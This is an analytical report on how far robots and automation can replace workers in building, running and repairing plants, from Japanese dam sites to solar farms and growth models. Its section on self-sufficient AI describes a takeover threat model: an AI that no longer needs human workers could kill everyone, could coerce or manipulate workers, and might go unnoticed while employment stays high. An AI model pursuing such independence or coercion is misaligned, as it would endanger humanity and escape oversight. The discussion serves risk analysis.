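Repairing wind turbine blades is a more repetitive job. The tip of a large blade moves at 80 metres per second or more, fast enough for rain to gradually wear away its front edge. Companies such as Aerones and Rope Robotics make robots that hang from ropes beside a stopped blade. The robot sands the worn edge, spreads filler and applies a new coating while an operator supervises through cameras. Without the robot, a technician would do this by hand while hanging from ropes. The task is simple because the damage is nearly always in the same place and a wind farm has many identical blades. The robot can't replace a gearbox,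 and technicians still have to rig it on each turbine.

A humanoid would be a poor choice for either job today, because it has to keep its balance and carry tools that a purpose-built machine has fixed in place. Its advantage would be in doing the many small jobs that come up too rarely to justify a purpose-built machine. Legs can also help with access. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (2026) reports that wheeled robots can't reach about 30 per cent of the inspection points in Chinese substations, though a four-legged robot could presumably reach many of these too.

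### The CNPC venture and a contest among substation robots

China Southern Power Grid tested robots on real substation jobs in November 2026. Yicai's *机器人走上作业一线* (2026) reports that 93 teams entered and 15 got through an online simulation to the practical round. Their robots had to inspect equipment, cut the power in an emergency and check for voltage before a meter replacement. Several teams said the real site was much harder than their laboratories, where the floor grip and equipment positions were ideal.

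Many of the teams failed at the cabinet doors. Liang Shouyu, an expert at the grid company, told Yicai that the underlying problem was deciding what to do over a long sequence of steps, which again points to control. He also said precise handling was difficult, since a robot has to pick the right tester and touch its tip to a small contact. He warned that people can't serve as remote backup once hundreds or thousands of robots are at work. Yicai lists reliability close to 100 per cent for key actions among its conditions for large-scale use. The contest results are discouraging for Neijiang, where the job is mainly opening cabinets and following a long procedure. People in the industry told Yicai that power-sector robots were still in small trials.

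Yicai's *电网引入具身智能* (2026) reports better results from the same company's inspection trials. In Guangzhou, humanoids and robot dogs identified more than 90 per cent of faults and took over more than 80 per cent of repetitive inspection. But according to the article, robots cannot yet do live-line work, carry out complex repairs or handle sudden faults.

Oil companies are also starting with inspection. China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC) plans a joint venture with Unitree and Beijing Fanjie, an AI start-up, to develop industrial robots. CNPC's manufacturing and investment arms would own 60 per cent of the venture, and the two partners would own 20 per cent each. The investment arm had already bought about 136 million yuan of Unitree's shares when Unitree went public in August 2026.

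CNPC can offer robot makers the access they lack to oilfields, refineries and tank farms, along with its rules for explosive atmospheres and its criteria for diagnosing faults. The plans in Unitree's listing documents are mostly for four-legged robots, some explosion-proof, that would patrol, look for leaks and survey the scene early in an accident. None of the planned jobs involves opening or repairing equipment.

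## Building plants: automated earthmoving, solar installation and hand-built pipework

Patrol robots and humanoids work in existing plants. Building a new plant takes different machines and, for a few years, far more people. Machines already move earth well on large open sites and can place panels on solar farms, but people still fit most of the pipes and cables in process plants.

### The Naruse dam, layer by layer

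The Naruse dam in northern Japan is 114.5 metres high and consists mostly of CSG (cemented sand and gravel), a material similar to concrete but cheaper. Trucks bring the material, bulldozers spread it in a thin layer and vibrating rollers compact it before the next layer is added. The construction company Kajima began running driverless machines there on a large scale in 2020. According to *A4CSEL*, by the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, they are ordinary models fitted with satellite receivers, gyroscopes, laser scanners and a computer, and they stop automatically for people and obstacles.

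Large dams suit this kind of automation because they have wide, open work areas and repeat the same steps many times, as Japan's land ministry notes in *ダム現場の働き方改革事例集*, a casebook on dam sites. *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション* (出石 and 浜本, 2024) describes how Kajima's engineers break the work into single movements and treat each cycle of hauling, spreading and rolling as a factory job. Software then decides which machine does which task and when.

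Even ten tasks can be done in 3.6 million different orders, so the software cannot check every possible schedule. Instead, it uses a genetic algorithm, which scores a set of schedules on measures such as time, cost and safety, combines parts of the better ones into new schedules, and repeats the process. Planning 12 hours of work for about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks takes around ten minutes.

During the shift, a control system sends each machine its next task and compares progress with the plan. The machines make small corrections themselves, for example when a truck has tipped its load slightly away from the planned spot.

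The trucks collect their loads from conveyors at one end of the dam and reverse for up to 600 metres to the bulldozers. Reversing saves turning round, but a human driver would find it very hard over that distance. 鹿島建設's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025), Kajima's entry for an industry award, describes how the trucks avoid each other. The system predicts their positions on straight stretches and lets one truck through at a time where routes cross. The loading equipment blocks satellite signals, so trucks near it find their position with other sensors.

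### Three controllers and 14 machines

From fiscal 2023, three controllers working in shifts ran 14 of these machines day and night from a room near Tokyo. The room is 400 kilometres from the dam, according to *美しい県土づくりNEWS* (2025), a newsletter from Iwate prefecture. When a 15-member team arrived to install the system, 鹿島・前田・竹中土木JV, the joint venture building the dam, had expected 23 machines to work at once.

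For the trucks alone, Kajima reports that one controller can supervise up to seven and replaces a crew of 11. Automation accounts for only part of that saving, because the crew of 11 is for the usual method, in which trucks drive all the way to the mixing plant. At Naruse, conveyors carry the material about 800 metres to the top of the dam. The automated trucks worked for only three and a half months in total.

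In May 2023 the site placed 281,000 cubic metres of CSG, a Japanese record for one month. The record before the project was set at the Kurobe dam in 1960. Snow limits the work to mid-April to mid-November (Ohi, Ogura and Matsumoto, 2025, *Construction Example of Japan's Largest Trapezoidal CSG Dam*), and the last CSG was placed on 20 November 2024. Most months were much slower than the record, and the average was about 124,000 cubic metres a month if the total of 4.33 million took five seasons of seven months.

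### What the crews at Naruse still did

At the end of December 2024, a month after the automated machines had finished, 376 people were still working on the dam (鹿島・前田・竹中土木JV, 2024). The number fell to 292 in September 2025 (鹿島・前田・竹中土木JV, 2025) and 175 in June 2026 (鹿島・前田・竹中土木JV, 2026). The contract was due to end in December 2026 but now runs to March 2028.

Most of the remaining work was concreting and finishing. Concrete makes up only 12 per cent of the dam's volume, but it forms the spillway, the outer faces and the tunnels inside, all of which need moulds and careful shaping. Between December 2024 and June 2026 the crews placed about 34,000 cubic metres of it, an eighth of the volume of CSG placed in the record month. They also put up a bridge and a building for the lift, and took apart the CSG plant.

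Some of this work is now partly automated. The ministry's casebook reports that a machine for moving the moulds on the dam's faces cut the crew to two-fifths of its former size, and another, for sloping sections, cut it to a fifth. A cart that measures electrical resistance to check how well the rollers have compacted the CSG replaced about 70 per cent of the testers. But a crane still has to lift the first mould-moving machine to each new level, and crews need time to install and remove the second. Controllers steered an excavator remotely to trim the CSG's irregular edges, because that work varies too much to automate.

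Other Japanese dam projects have had more trouble. In the quarry that supplied Naruse, another contractor ran a single driverless truck, loaded by a person in an excavator, and the truck's radio link sometimes failed. At the Omoigawa project, faults in equipment and communications made automated machines inefficient. An automatic cable crane at the Asuwagawa dam was slower and less accurate than a skilled operator, and one person cannot legally watch two such cranes at once.

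Automated construction is still rare in Japan, but it is spreading beyond dams. 国土交通省's *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025 年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026), the land ministry's yearly review, reports that nine national projects used it in fiscal 2025, up from four. Teleoperated machines worked on 41, up from 21. An award entry published by JCMA (2026), the country's construction machinery association, describes a job where machines loaded, hauled and spread earth without operators on board. On a housing-land project near Sendai, one person supervised an automated bulldozer, an automated roller and four trucks with drivers. Automation is harder to justify on small sites like this because the machines need costly modifications and a good data network, and the job may last only months.

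### Excavators with empty cabs

Contractors are now paying for driverless excavators, although digging is less regular than spreading layers. In mid-August 2026, Bedrock Robotics, an American company founded by former Waymo engineers, began paid digging with nobody in the cab, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). In 2023, researchers studying mines saw no sign that driverless excavators were coming soon.

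Its customers include a water treatment project in Nevada and a site where the contractor Zachry has to move 1.2 million cubic yards (about 920,000 cubic metres) of earth. A site manager sets the plan, and the excavator determines how to carry it out. It works next to other equipment and stops if a person comes too close, Construction Dive reports. If it makes no progress, it alerts a person.

For now the excavators do the rough work of clearing earth, moving it from high ground to low, and preparing for foundations (Oitzman, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*). A customer plans to test them on trenches, which require the machine to follow an exact line and depth. Bedrock says its equipment fits onto an existing excavator in a day, but in August it was using only new machines that it had equipped and tested at its headquarters. It doesn't seem to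 have published how much earth its excavators move per hour or how often they need help, so their effect on labour is unknown.

Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving* reports that in June 2026 the Swiss builder KIBAG became the first to put an autonomous excavator from Develon and Gravis Robotics into practical use. *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) describes a new runway in Puerto Rico where one operator supervises three driverless rollers.

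### Placing solar panels

A solar farm involves assembly as well as earthmoving, but it is about the simplest power station to assemble. Steel piles hold up long rows of rails that carry the panels. Companies such as Built Robotics make machines that find each pile's position by satellite and hammer the pile in. An underground rock can stop or twist a pile, and then a crew has to drill a hole or move the pile.

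The best results for panels come from Maximo, a robotics company that grew out of the American utility AES. In March 2026 it finished placing 100 megawatts of panels at the Bellefield solar farm in California with four robots. A large arm picks up each panel and lays it on the rails. On an earlier version that The Robot Report describes, a smaller arm reached underneath to finish attaching the panel, while cameras and lasers located the panels, the mounts and the crew. A tractor towed that version, but the Bellefield robots drive themselves on tracks between rows, according to heise online's *Maximo robots install solar modules almost twice as fast as humans*.

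PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these* (2026) gives the company's figures: 400 to 500 panels per shift, presumably for each robot, and up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly twice the usual rate in the region. Maximo gives no crew size, but these numbers allow an estimate:

people per robot = panels per shift ÷ (hours per shift × panels per person-hour)

At 24 panels per person per hour, a crew using the robot would need 1.9 people to install 450 panels in a ten-hour shift, or 2.6 to install 500 in eight hours. A crew working by hand would need about four or five people to keep up, so the robot seems to replace roughly half the crew. The saving may be smaller, since 24 panels an hour is the best rate, not the average.

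The robots also do the heaviest lifting. Each panel weighs 34 to 45 kilograms, and without the robots, people lift panels for eight to ten hours a day.

A repeated layout on open ground helps the robots. Nearly all the panels are the same size, and each goes a fixed distance from the last, so the robot only has to correct small errors in position. Nothing blocks the satellite signals or the arm's movement. A badly placed panel affects little else, and a person can fix it later. The repetition also produces data quickly, with 100 megawatts giving Maximo data from 180,000 installations. Adapting to a different panel or rail used to require long redevelopment, but the company says these data now make it much easier.

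### The rest of a solar farm

If 180,000 is also the number of panels, placing them at 24 per person-hour takes 7,500 person-hours. At 12.5 per person-hour, a typical manual rate based on Maximo's figures, it takes 14,400. The robots therefore save at most 6,900 person-hours, or about 3.5 person-years. If the whole farm takes 200,000 person-hours to build, which is only a guess, that saving is about 3 per cent of the labour.

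Electricians do much of the remaining work. AES describes Maximo's job as the "mechanical installation" of panels, which leaves out the wiring. Crews plug the panels together in strings, and the voltages add up:

string voltage = number of panels × voltage of each panel

A string of 27 panels at 50 volts each reaches 1,350 volts, enough to kill. A farm with 180,000 panels would have almost 6,700 such strings. Electricians check each string for correct voltage, correct polarity and damaged insulation. A reading of zero may mean one plug is loose, and somebody has to walk along the row to find it.

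Other crews unload the panels, dig cable trenches, and connect the inverters and transformers. The inverters turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, and the transformers raise the voltage for the grid. During commissioning, engineers set the protection equipment, switch on one section at a time, and prove to the grid company that the farm works as it should. Plugging in connectors is repetitive, and robots may learn to do it soon. Commissioning is harder to automate because much of it is finding out why something doesn't work.

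### Yggdrasil and Vogtle

Process plants and nuclear power stations need far more labour than solar farms, and little of it is repetitive. Pipefitters, welders, electricians and scaffolders do most of the work once the foundations and main steelwork are in place. Each pipe has its own shape and must fit between other pipes, cable trays and steel beams that different crews installed.

In the presentation *Setting new standards through Yggdrasil*, Aker BP manager Holden gives a figure of more than 65,000 person-years for the company's Yggdrasil development, about 160 times the labour of the 2026 refinery turnaround at Regina. Holden doesn't define the figure, which appears next to the cost of the whole development, including its three platforms, 55 wells, seabed equipment, pipelines and power cables from shore.

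The 65,000 person-years probably include people at suppliers who make the steel, machinery and drilling rigs. The budget at the time was 115 billion Norwegian kroner, or about 1.8 million for each person-year, which would leave little for buying those things if all the work were done at the building yards and offshore. The total might also include some of the work of running the platforms.

Offshore Engineer reports that the Verdal yard in Norway spent nearly 3,500 person-years on four jackets (the steel frames that stand on the seabed) and two topsides (the decks that hold the equipment). The structures were split between Aker BP's two big developments, Yggdrasil and Valhall PWP-Fenris.

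Nuclear projects more often publish their peak workforce. At Vogtle in Georgia, USA, where the utility Georgia Power and its partners completed two reactors in 2023 and 2024, more than 9,000 people were on site at the peak.

| Project | Figure | What it covers | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yggdrasil | Over 65,000 person-years | Apparently the whole development | Whether it includes suppliers and operation |
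| Verdal yard | Nearly 3,500 person-years | Four jackets and two topsides | Other yards, wells, installation at sea |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | Over 9,000 people | Workers on site at the busiest time | Factory work; how long the peak lasted |

### What workshops and modules have moved off site

Contractors make as much of the pipework as they can in workshops. They cut and weld pipe into sections small enough to fit on a truck, called spools, and bolt or weld the spools together on site.

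Welding machines work best in the workshop because a motor can turn the pipe while the torch stays at the top, where the molten metal lies flat. A camera or laser tracks the joint to keep the torch centred. A pipe 324 millimetres across has a circumference of just over a metre, so one pass at 300 millimetres a minute takes about 3.4 minutes. Thick pipe needs several passes, which a machine can make without stopping to change position. On site the pipe can't turn, so the torch has to travel round it, as in repair welding. A person has to line up the pipe ends both in the workshop and on site.

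Suppose a plant has 10,000 pipe welds, of which 7,000 are in the workshop and take two person-hours each, while the 3,000 on site take six each because of scaffolding, access and weather. The total is:

7,000 × 2 + 3,000 × 6 = 32,000 person-hours

If robots halve the workshop hours, the total falls by 7,000 hours, or 22 per cent. Moving 1,750 of the site welds into the workshop would save the same number of hours without any robots. The numbers are invented, but they show why contractors have put so much effort into moving welding off site.

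Whole parts of a plant can be built the same way, as modules. A yard builds a steel frame and installs the pumps, pipes and cables inside it, then a ship or heavy trailer takes it to the site. Hugin A, the largest Yggdrasil platform, has a topside of 29,000 tonnes. According to Holden, yards in Egersund and Dubai worked on its utility and well modules, while others on the Norwegian coast built the living quarters, the flare and the jacket. The yards could work at the same time, and their workers did not need offshore accommodation.

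Most of this labour has moved to better places to work. Pipefitters in Dubai still fit the pipes, but they have cranes, level floors and a workshop nearby. Aker Solutions, which owns the Verdal yard, says it has invested in robotics and digital tools during these projects, but it doesn't say how many hours they saved.

Modules can also fail to save time. The reactor design at Vogtle relied heavily on factory-built modules, but a factory in Louisiana delivered many of them late and with faults, which held up work on site. A module's design has to be nearly complete before building starts, so a late change can mean cutting out finished pipework.

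### Fitting, connecting and testing in place

When the modules arrive, their pipes have to line up. A 10-metre pipe that leaves its module at an angle 0.1 degrees off will be 17 millimetres out of place at its far end, too far to pull into line without straining the flange. Crews therefore leave some spools too long, measure the actual gap with a laser scanner, cut the pipe to length and make the last weld by hand.

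Electricians pull cables from one module to the next and connect thousands of wires, many in cramped cabinets. Other crews add the insulation and paint the joints after the welds have passed their tests. Scaffolders put up and take down the platforms that all these workers use.

Then each instrument needs a loop check, which proves that it connects to the right point in the control system. Many instruments send their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps:

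current = 4 + 16 × (reading ÷ full scale)

To check an instrument loop, a technician at the instrument sends 12 milliamps down the wire, and a colleague in the control room confirms that the screen shows half of full scale. If each of 5,000 loops takes two people an hour, the checks take 10,000 person-hours, or five person-years. Digital instruments can automate part of this, but somebody still has to find the crossed wire when a check fails.

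At nuclear plants, inspectors must also be able to trace safety-related parts and welds to their records, and if a record is missing, the work may have to be redone.

### Building a plant and running it for 30 years

A platform that normally has no crew should be an extreme case, because it needs so little labour to run. Hugin B, the unmanned wellhead platform at Yggdrasil, is a good example. The estimate for building it rests on one assumption:

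- Its jacket and topside took an equal share of the work at Verdal, or two-sixths of 3,500 person-years. That is about 1,170. Drilling the wells, making the equipment and installing the platform at sea are extra.

Running it needs three more:

- Visitors spend two person-years a year on board, as on the similar Oseberg H.
- The platform uses a third of the labour of a gangway ship that needs 37 person-years a year, or about 12.
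- Staff ashore and on the host platform spend four person-years a year on control and planning.

Building the platform takes more than twice as much labour as operating it for 30 years, which takes 18 person-years a year, or 540 in total.

A nuclear station is a useful comparison because it has a large permanent staff. Georgia Power says Vogtle's two new reactors provide 800 permanent jobs. Suppose the construction workforce averaged half its peak, or 4,500 people, for the 11 years from the first concrete for the reactors to the second reactor's completion. Construction would then have taken 49,500 person-years. For operation, suppose each reactor shuts down for refuelling every 18 months and each shutdown brings in 1,000 extra people for a month. Refuelling would then add about 110 person-years of work a year to the permanent staff's 800.

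| | Hugin B | Vogtle 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 1,170 person-years | 49,500 person-years |
| Running for one year | 18 | 910 |
| Running for 30 years | 540 | 27,300 |
| Building ÷ 30 years of running | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Vogtle took much longer to build than planned. If the same average workforce had finished in six years, construction would have taken 27,000 person-years, about the same as 30 years of operation. Reactors can run for 60 years or more, and over that time operation would take more work than construction, even at Vogtle's actual pace.

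### Labour in a fast-growing industry

The 30-year comparison understates the importance of construction when an industry is growing, because the builders' work comes first. In any one year:

construction labour ÷ operating labour = growth rate × (labour to build a plant ÷ yearly labour to run it)

This counts only additional plants, and replacing old ones would add to the construction labour. Construction and operation need equal amounts of labour when the number of plants grows by 1.5 per cent a year for plants like Hugin B, or 1.8 per cent for stations like Vogtle. At 10 per cent growth, construction needs about six times as many people as operation for plants like Hugin B and about five times as many for stations like Vogtle. If the number of plants doubled in a year, construction would need 50 to 65 times as many people as operation.

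Repetition would probably lower these ratios, since crews get faster when they build the same plant repeatedly. But even if repetition halved construction labour, building plants would still take more people than running them at any growth rate above about 4 per cent. Long projects raise the ratios, because builders start work years in advance on plants for a larger future industry.

American power generation had about one and a half times as many construction workers as utility workers in 2025, according to the Department of Energy, although the construction figure includes rooftop solar installers.

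Mines may be an exception because they need so many people to run. If a coal mine with 1,100 employees, about as many as Caojiatan, took 10,000 person-years to build (another guess), growth would have to exceed 11 per cent a year before construction needed more labour than operation. For most process plants and power stations, though, construction needs more labour than operation when industry expands fast, and most of the construction labour is in the trades that machines have changed least.

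## How soon machines could replace the remaining workforce

Forecasts of when machines could take over the remaining work of building, running and repairing plants range from a few years to never. Forecasters differ mainly in their assumptions about robots.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra described a milestone called self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It would be reached when a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, the AI would have to repair and eventually replace its power plants and data centres. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and build new power plants to run them.

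AI self-sufficiency depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do. AI that could maintain the power grid through robots might still not be self-sufficient if people were doing that work.

Replacing the remaining workforce matters to AI risk because an AI that relied on people for power and repairs could not outlast them. It would have to become self-sufficient before it could kill everyone without also destroying itself. According to an article by AI Impacts, a research group, AI chips last only about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them is in engineers' heads. An AI could practise the missing skills first, but people would probably notice if it started running its own chip factory. One reader objected that the article overlooks obvious ways for an AI to reduce these problems.

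An AI's need for human workers is only a partial safeguard, because it might take control and then manipulate or coerce people into working for it. Doing this is much easier with a few hundred workers than with millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Nobody seems to have counted them, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time.

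### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Cotra expects AI to get much better at learning unfamiliar tasks while companies automate physical work. She thinks robots will develop as language models did, with training on a broad mix of tasks producing many skills at about the same time. The shortage of AI chips also gives companies a strong reason to automate the factories that make them. Her forecast assumes that the main thing robots lack is good control. It also relies partly on her view that a very intelligent AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

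Lee's doubts come from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried lunch across a university campus at four miles an hour. They seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still uncommon, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and low profits held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

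He also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that AI could learn these skills by training on the work itself, or by trial and error.

Both have said what would change their forecasts. Lee would forecast an earlier date if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids rose rapidly, even if their hands were poor. Cotra would forecast a later one if general-purpose robots stopped improving, or if machines weren't taking over more of the tasks in chip factories and power plants within a few years.

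The evidence from 2026 favours Cotra on robot control and production. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, less than a sixth of the output expected for 2026. But Lee's test also includes cost and ease of repair, and there is still little evidence that robots last in heavy work.

### An economy that builds its own workers

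Binder asks the narrower question of how fast industry could grow if machines could do all the work. His August 2026 calculation uses US input-output tables, in which the government records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining.

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* sets out the method in full. In its simplest form, the balanced-growth equation is:

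x = Ax + Dx + gKx

- x is the list of yearly outputs of all the industries, 398 in the main version.
- A is a table of the materials and services each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- D is a table of what each industry needs to replace worn-out equipment and buildings, per dollar of output.
- K is a table of the equipment and buildings each industry must have per dollar of yearly output.
- g is the yearly growth rate, which is the same for every industry.

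Industry therefore uses everything it makes as materials, as replacements for worn-out equipment or as new capacity, and nothing goes to consumers. Only one set of relative sizes lets all industries grow at the same rate, and that rate is the fastest the economy can sustain.

With a single industry, the equation is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and requires 50 cents' worth of equipment. The remaining 40 cents buys new equipment, so:

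g = (1 − 0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g, or a little over ten months.

Binder adds two more industries to replace human labour, one making robot bodies and one selling computing. Every industry buys from both in proportion to its wage bill. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. A $425,000 share of a data centre handles the mental work of about 130 workers.

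With construction delays and costlier mining taken into account, the economy would double every nine to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week factories run. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double about every 20 months. Today's economy would start more slowly because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, energy output takes about four years to double, and then about two more to double again.

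Growth could be faster still if companies changed their methods to suit cheap robot labour. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months in that case. Some of the gain would come from going back to old methods. A steel mill in 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which is an advantage when robots are cheap and machinery limits growth.

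The price of robots has little effect on how quickly the economy doubles. Leaving out construction delays, an economy with robots and computing ten times as expensive still doubles in just over two years. This also weakens the objection that repair robots would spend most of their time waiting for something to break. A robot that works a tenth as often costs about ten times as much per hour of work, and the more expensive case already covers that.

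Binder's result depends heavily on the assumption that robots can do every physical job, including fitting blinds in a refinery and pulling cables through a new plant, which no robot has yet been shown to do unaided. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. Binder accepts that full automation may not happen, but regards that as a question about technology rather than economics.

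### AI directing human workers

Industry might speed up before capable robots exist. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them and build more robots, and eventually very small machines do the building.

Directing people requires no progress in robotics. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could watch what they do, advise them as they work and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three rough figures:

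2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

The rounded estimate is about ten. The extra manual workers are people whose office jobs AI has taken over. The estimate is probably too high. Well-run companies are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the benefit twice.

If fitters worked faster, a refinery already running at full capacity would need less labour for its shutdowns, though it wouldn't make more petrol. Doubling productivity at the Regina turnaround would save 408,000 person-hours, about five times the saving estimated earlier from better cleaning and inspection machines and less scaffolding. For existing plants, AI that helps people work better may therefore matter sooner than robots that replace them.

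In the robot stage, Forethought assumes today's physical technology, with AI controlling robots as well as people control their own bodies. The number of robots would double in about a year at first, although the estimate in an appendix is "a few years". The final stage is much more speculative. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that tiny machines could double in number in days or weeks because populations of fruit flies and rats can.

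### The last 5 per cent of the work

Full automation may not be necessary for rapid growth. Binder argues that a few tasks only people can do would hardly matter, because workers freed from all the other tasks could do them. If a share s of today's labour stays human, output can grow by a factor of:

1 ÷ s

If people still do 5 per cent of the work, output can grow 20-fold before workers run out. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects engineers to have automated most of the remaining tasks by then.

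The arithmetic is correct if any worker can do any of the remaining tasks, wherever they come up. When only some workers have the skills, the limit becomes:

share of workers with the skills ÷ s

| Who can do the remaining 5% of the work | How far output can grow |
|---|---|
| Every worker | 20-fold |
| One worker in five | 4-fold |
| Only the 5% who do it now | No growth |

Boilermakers made up 19 per cent of the workforce in the Alberta projection for heavy industry. If machines took over every other trade but none of the boilermakers' work, the industry could not grow until it trained more boilermakers. Even if all the other workers retrained as boilermakers, it could grow only about fivefold.

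Location can also tighten the limit. Lee describes a mine in Chile where machines do 99 per cent of the work, but somebody has to be there for the rest. Suppose a plant has 100 workers, and automation leaves only enough work for five. Faults can happen at any hour, so the plant keeps an operator, a mechanic and an electrician on site around the clock. Filling those three posts takes about 13 people, who are busy less than 40 per cent of the time. The original 100 workers can therefore run fewer than eight such plants, instead of the 20 they could run if each plant needed only five people.

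A travelling crew avoids some of that waiting but spends time on the road. If a two-hour repair requires six hours of travel, the human share rises from 5 to 20 per cent, and output can grow only fivefold.

Fast growth can also raise s by itself, because it calls for more builders, and people still do most of the pipework.

### Retraining, moving and guiding workers

The strongest reply is that these limits can all change. Workers can learn a new trade or move to where the jobs are, and AI can guide people who lack experience. Cotra imagines unskilled workers wearing head cameras while an AI gives them spoken instructions. Lee agrees that a society could in theory run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand.

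In the example of the plant with 100 workers, AI guidance might let one person cover all three posts. Keeping one person on site at all times takes about 4.4 workers, but the work itself requires five, so the limit would return to 20-fold.

Guidance would help more with some tasks than others. An AI can tell a beginner which valve to close, but it can't give them a welder's manual skill, and some jobs need two people however good the guidance is. Training time matters a great deal when industry is growing fast. If a trade takes four years to learn and output doubles every year, industry will be 16 times as large by the time the first trainees qualify. If AI cuts the training to three months, industry will have grown by only 19 per cent. Binder's argument therefore applies better to tasks that people can learn quickly than to skilled trades.

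Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, are more pessimistic about unautomated tasks. In their model, the slowest tasks limit total output however fast machines do the rest. Growth speeds up in their main simulation, but output per person in 2040 is only 4 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. If people always do a small set of tasks, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at them.

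The two sides disagree mostly about how quickly automation will spread. Binder starts by assuming full automation, while Jones and Tonetti project its pace from the past. Jones and Tonetti's numbers are preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate how much work machines had already taken over, and they call that estimate the weak link in their results.

### How quickly robots could spread

In a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become able to do most manual work. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. New factories take time to build, and manufacturers currently make enough precision joint gears for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

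If production then doubled every year, starting from 10 million a year, manufacturers would have built 100 million humanoids by about the end of 2033. Starting from 3 million a year, they would reach that total during 2035. Those dates are six to eight years after the surge in demand, compared with Lee's 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use. But the estimate assumes the robots are already useful by the end of 2027 and doesn't count replacements for any that wear out.

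Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) gives reasons to expect slower change. It finds that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings, and that they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

Past prices may be a poor guide, since Chinese companies now sell four-legged robots for less than a tenth of what Boston Dynamics charges. For heavy industry, Anthropic's findings on individual jobs matter more, because a lower price wouldn't help where robots can't do the work. Driving is among the jobs they do best, but they can do little general repair work even in highly controlled surroundings.

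### Fewer workers, faster growth and no workers

A forecast that "machines will replace the workforce" could refer to any of three thresholds.

**Fewer workers per plant.** Some sites reached this point years ago. Mines in the Pilbara did so with driverless trucks, and unmanned platforms did so with simpler equipment. Neither needed general-purpose robots, and more sites can cut staff without bringing self-sufficient AI much closer.

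Plants can still employ people without labour limiting growth, but once every available worker is busy, the human share of the work, s, has to halve each time output doubles. Anthropic finds that each year robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, the remainder takes 34 years to halve, even if companies use every new ability immediately. For output to double every year, progress would have to be about 34 times the historical rate.

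Self-sufficient AI would have to run with **no workers at all**, even for rare faults and jobs that come up once in a decade. In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes adequacy, the point at which machines could barely keep producing without people, from supremacy, the point at which removing people would raise output. She expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and supremacy perhaps three years after that. Power plants, chip factories and the rest of the supply chain would follow as companies built enough robots and put AI to work in more places.

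Between adequacy and supremacy, companies would still have good reason to employ people, because people would make their plants more productive. An AI could therefore reach the point where it could survive without human workers while millions of them still had jobs, so employment figures would be a poor warning sign.
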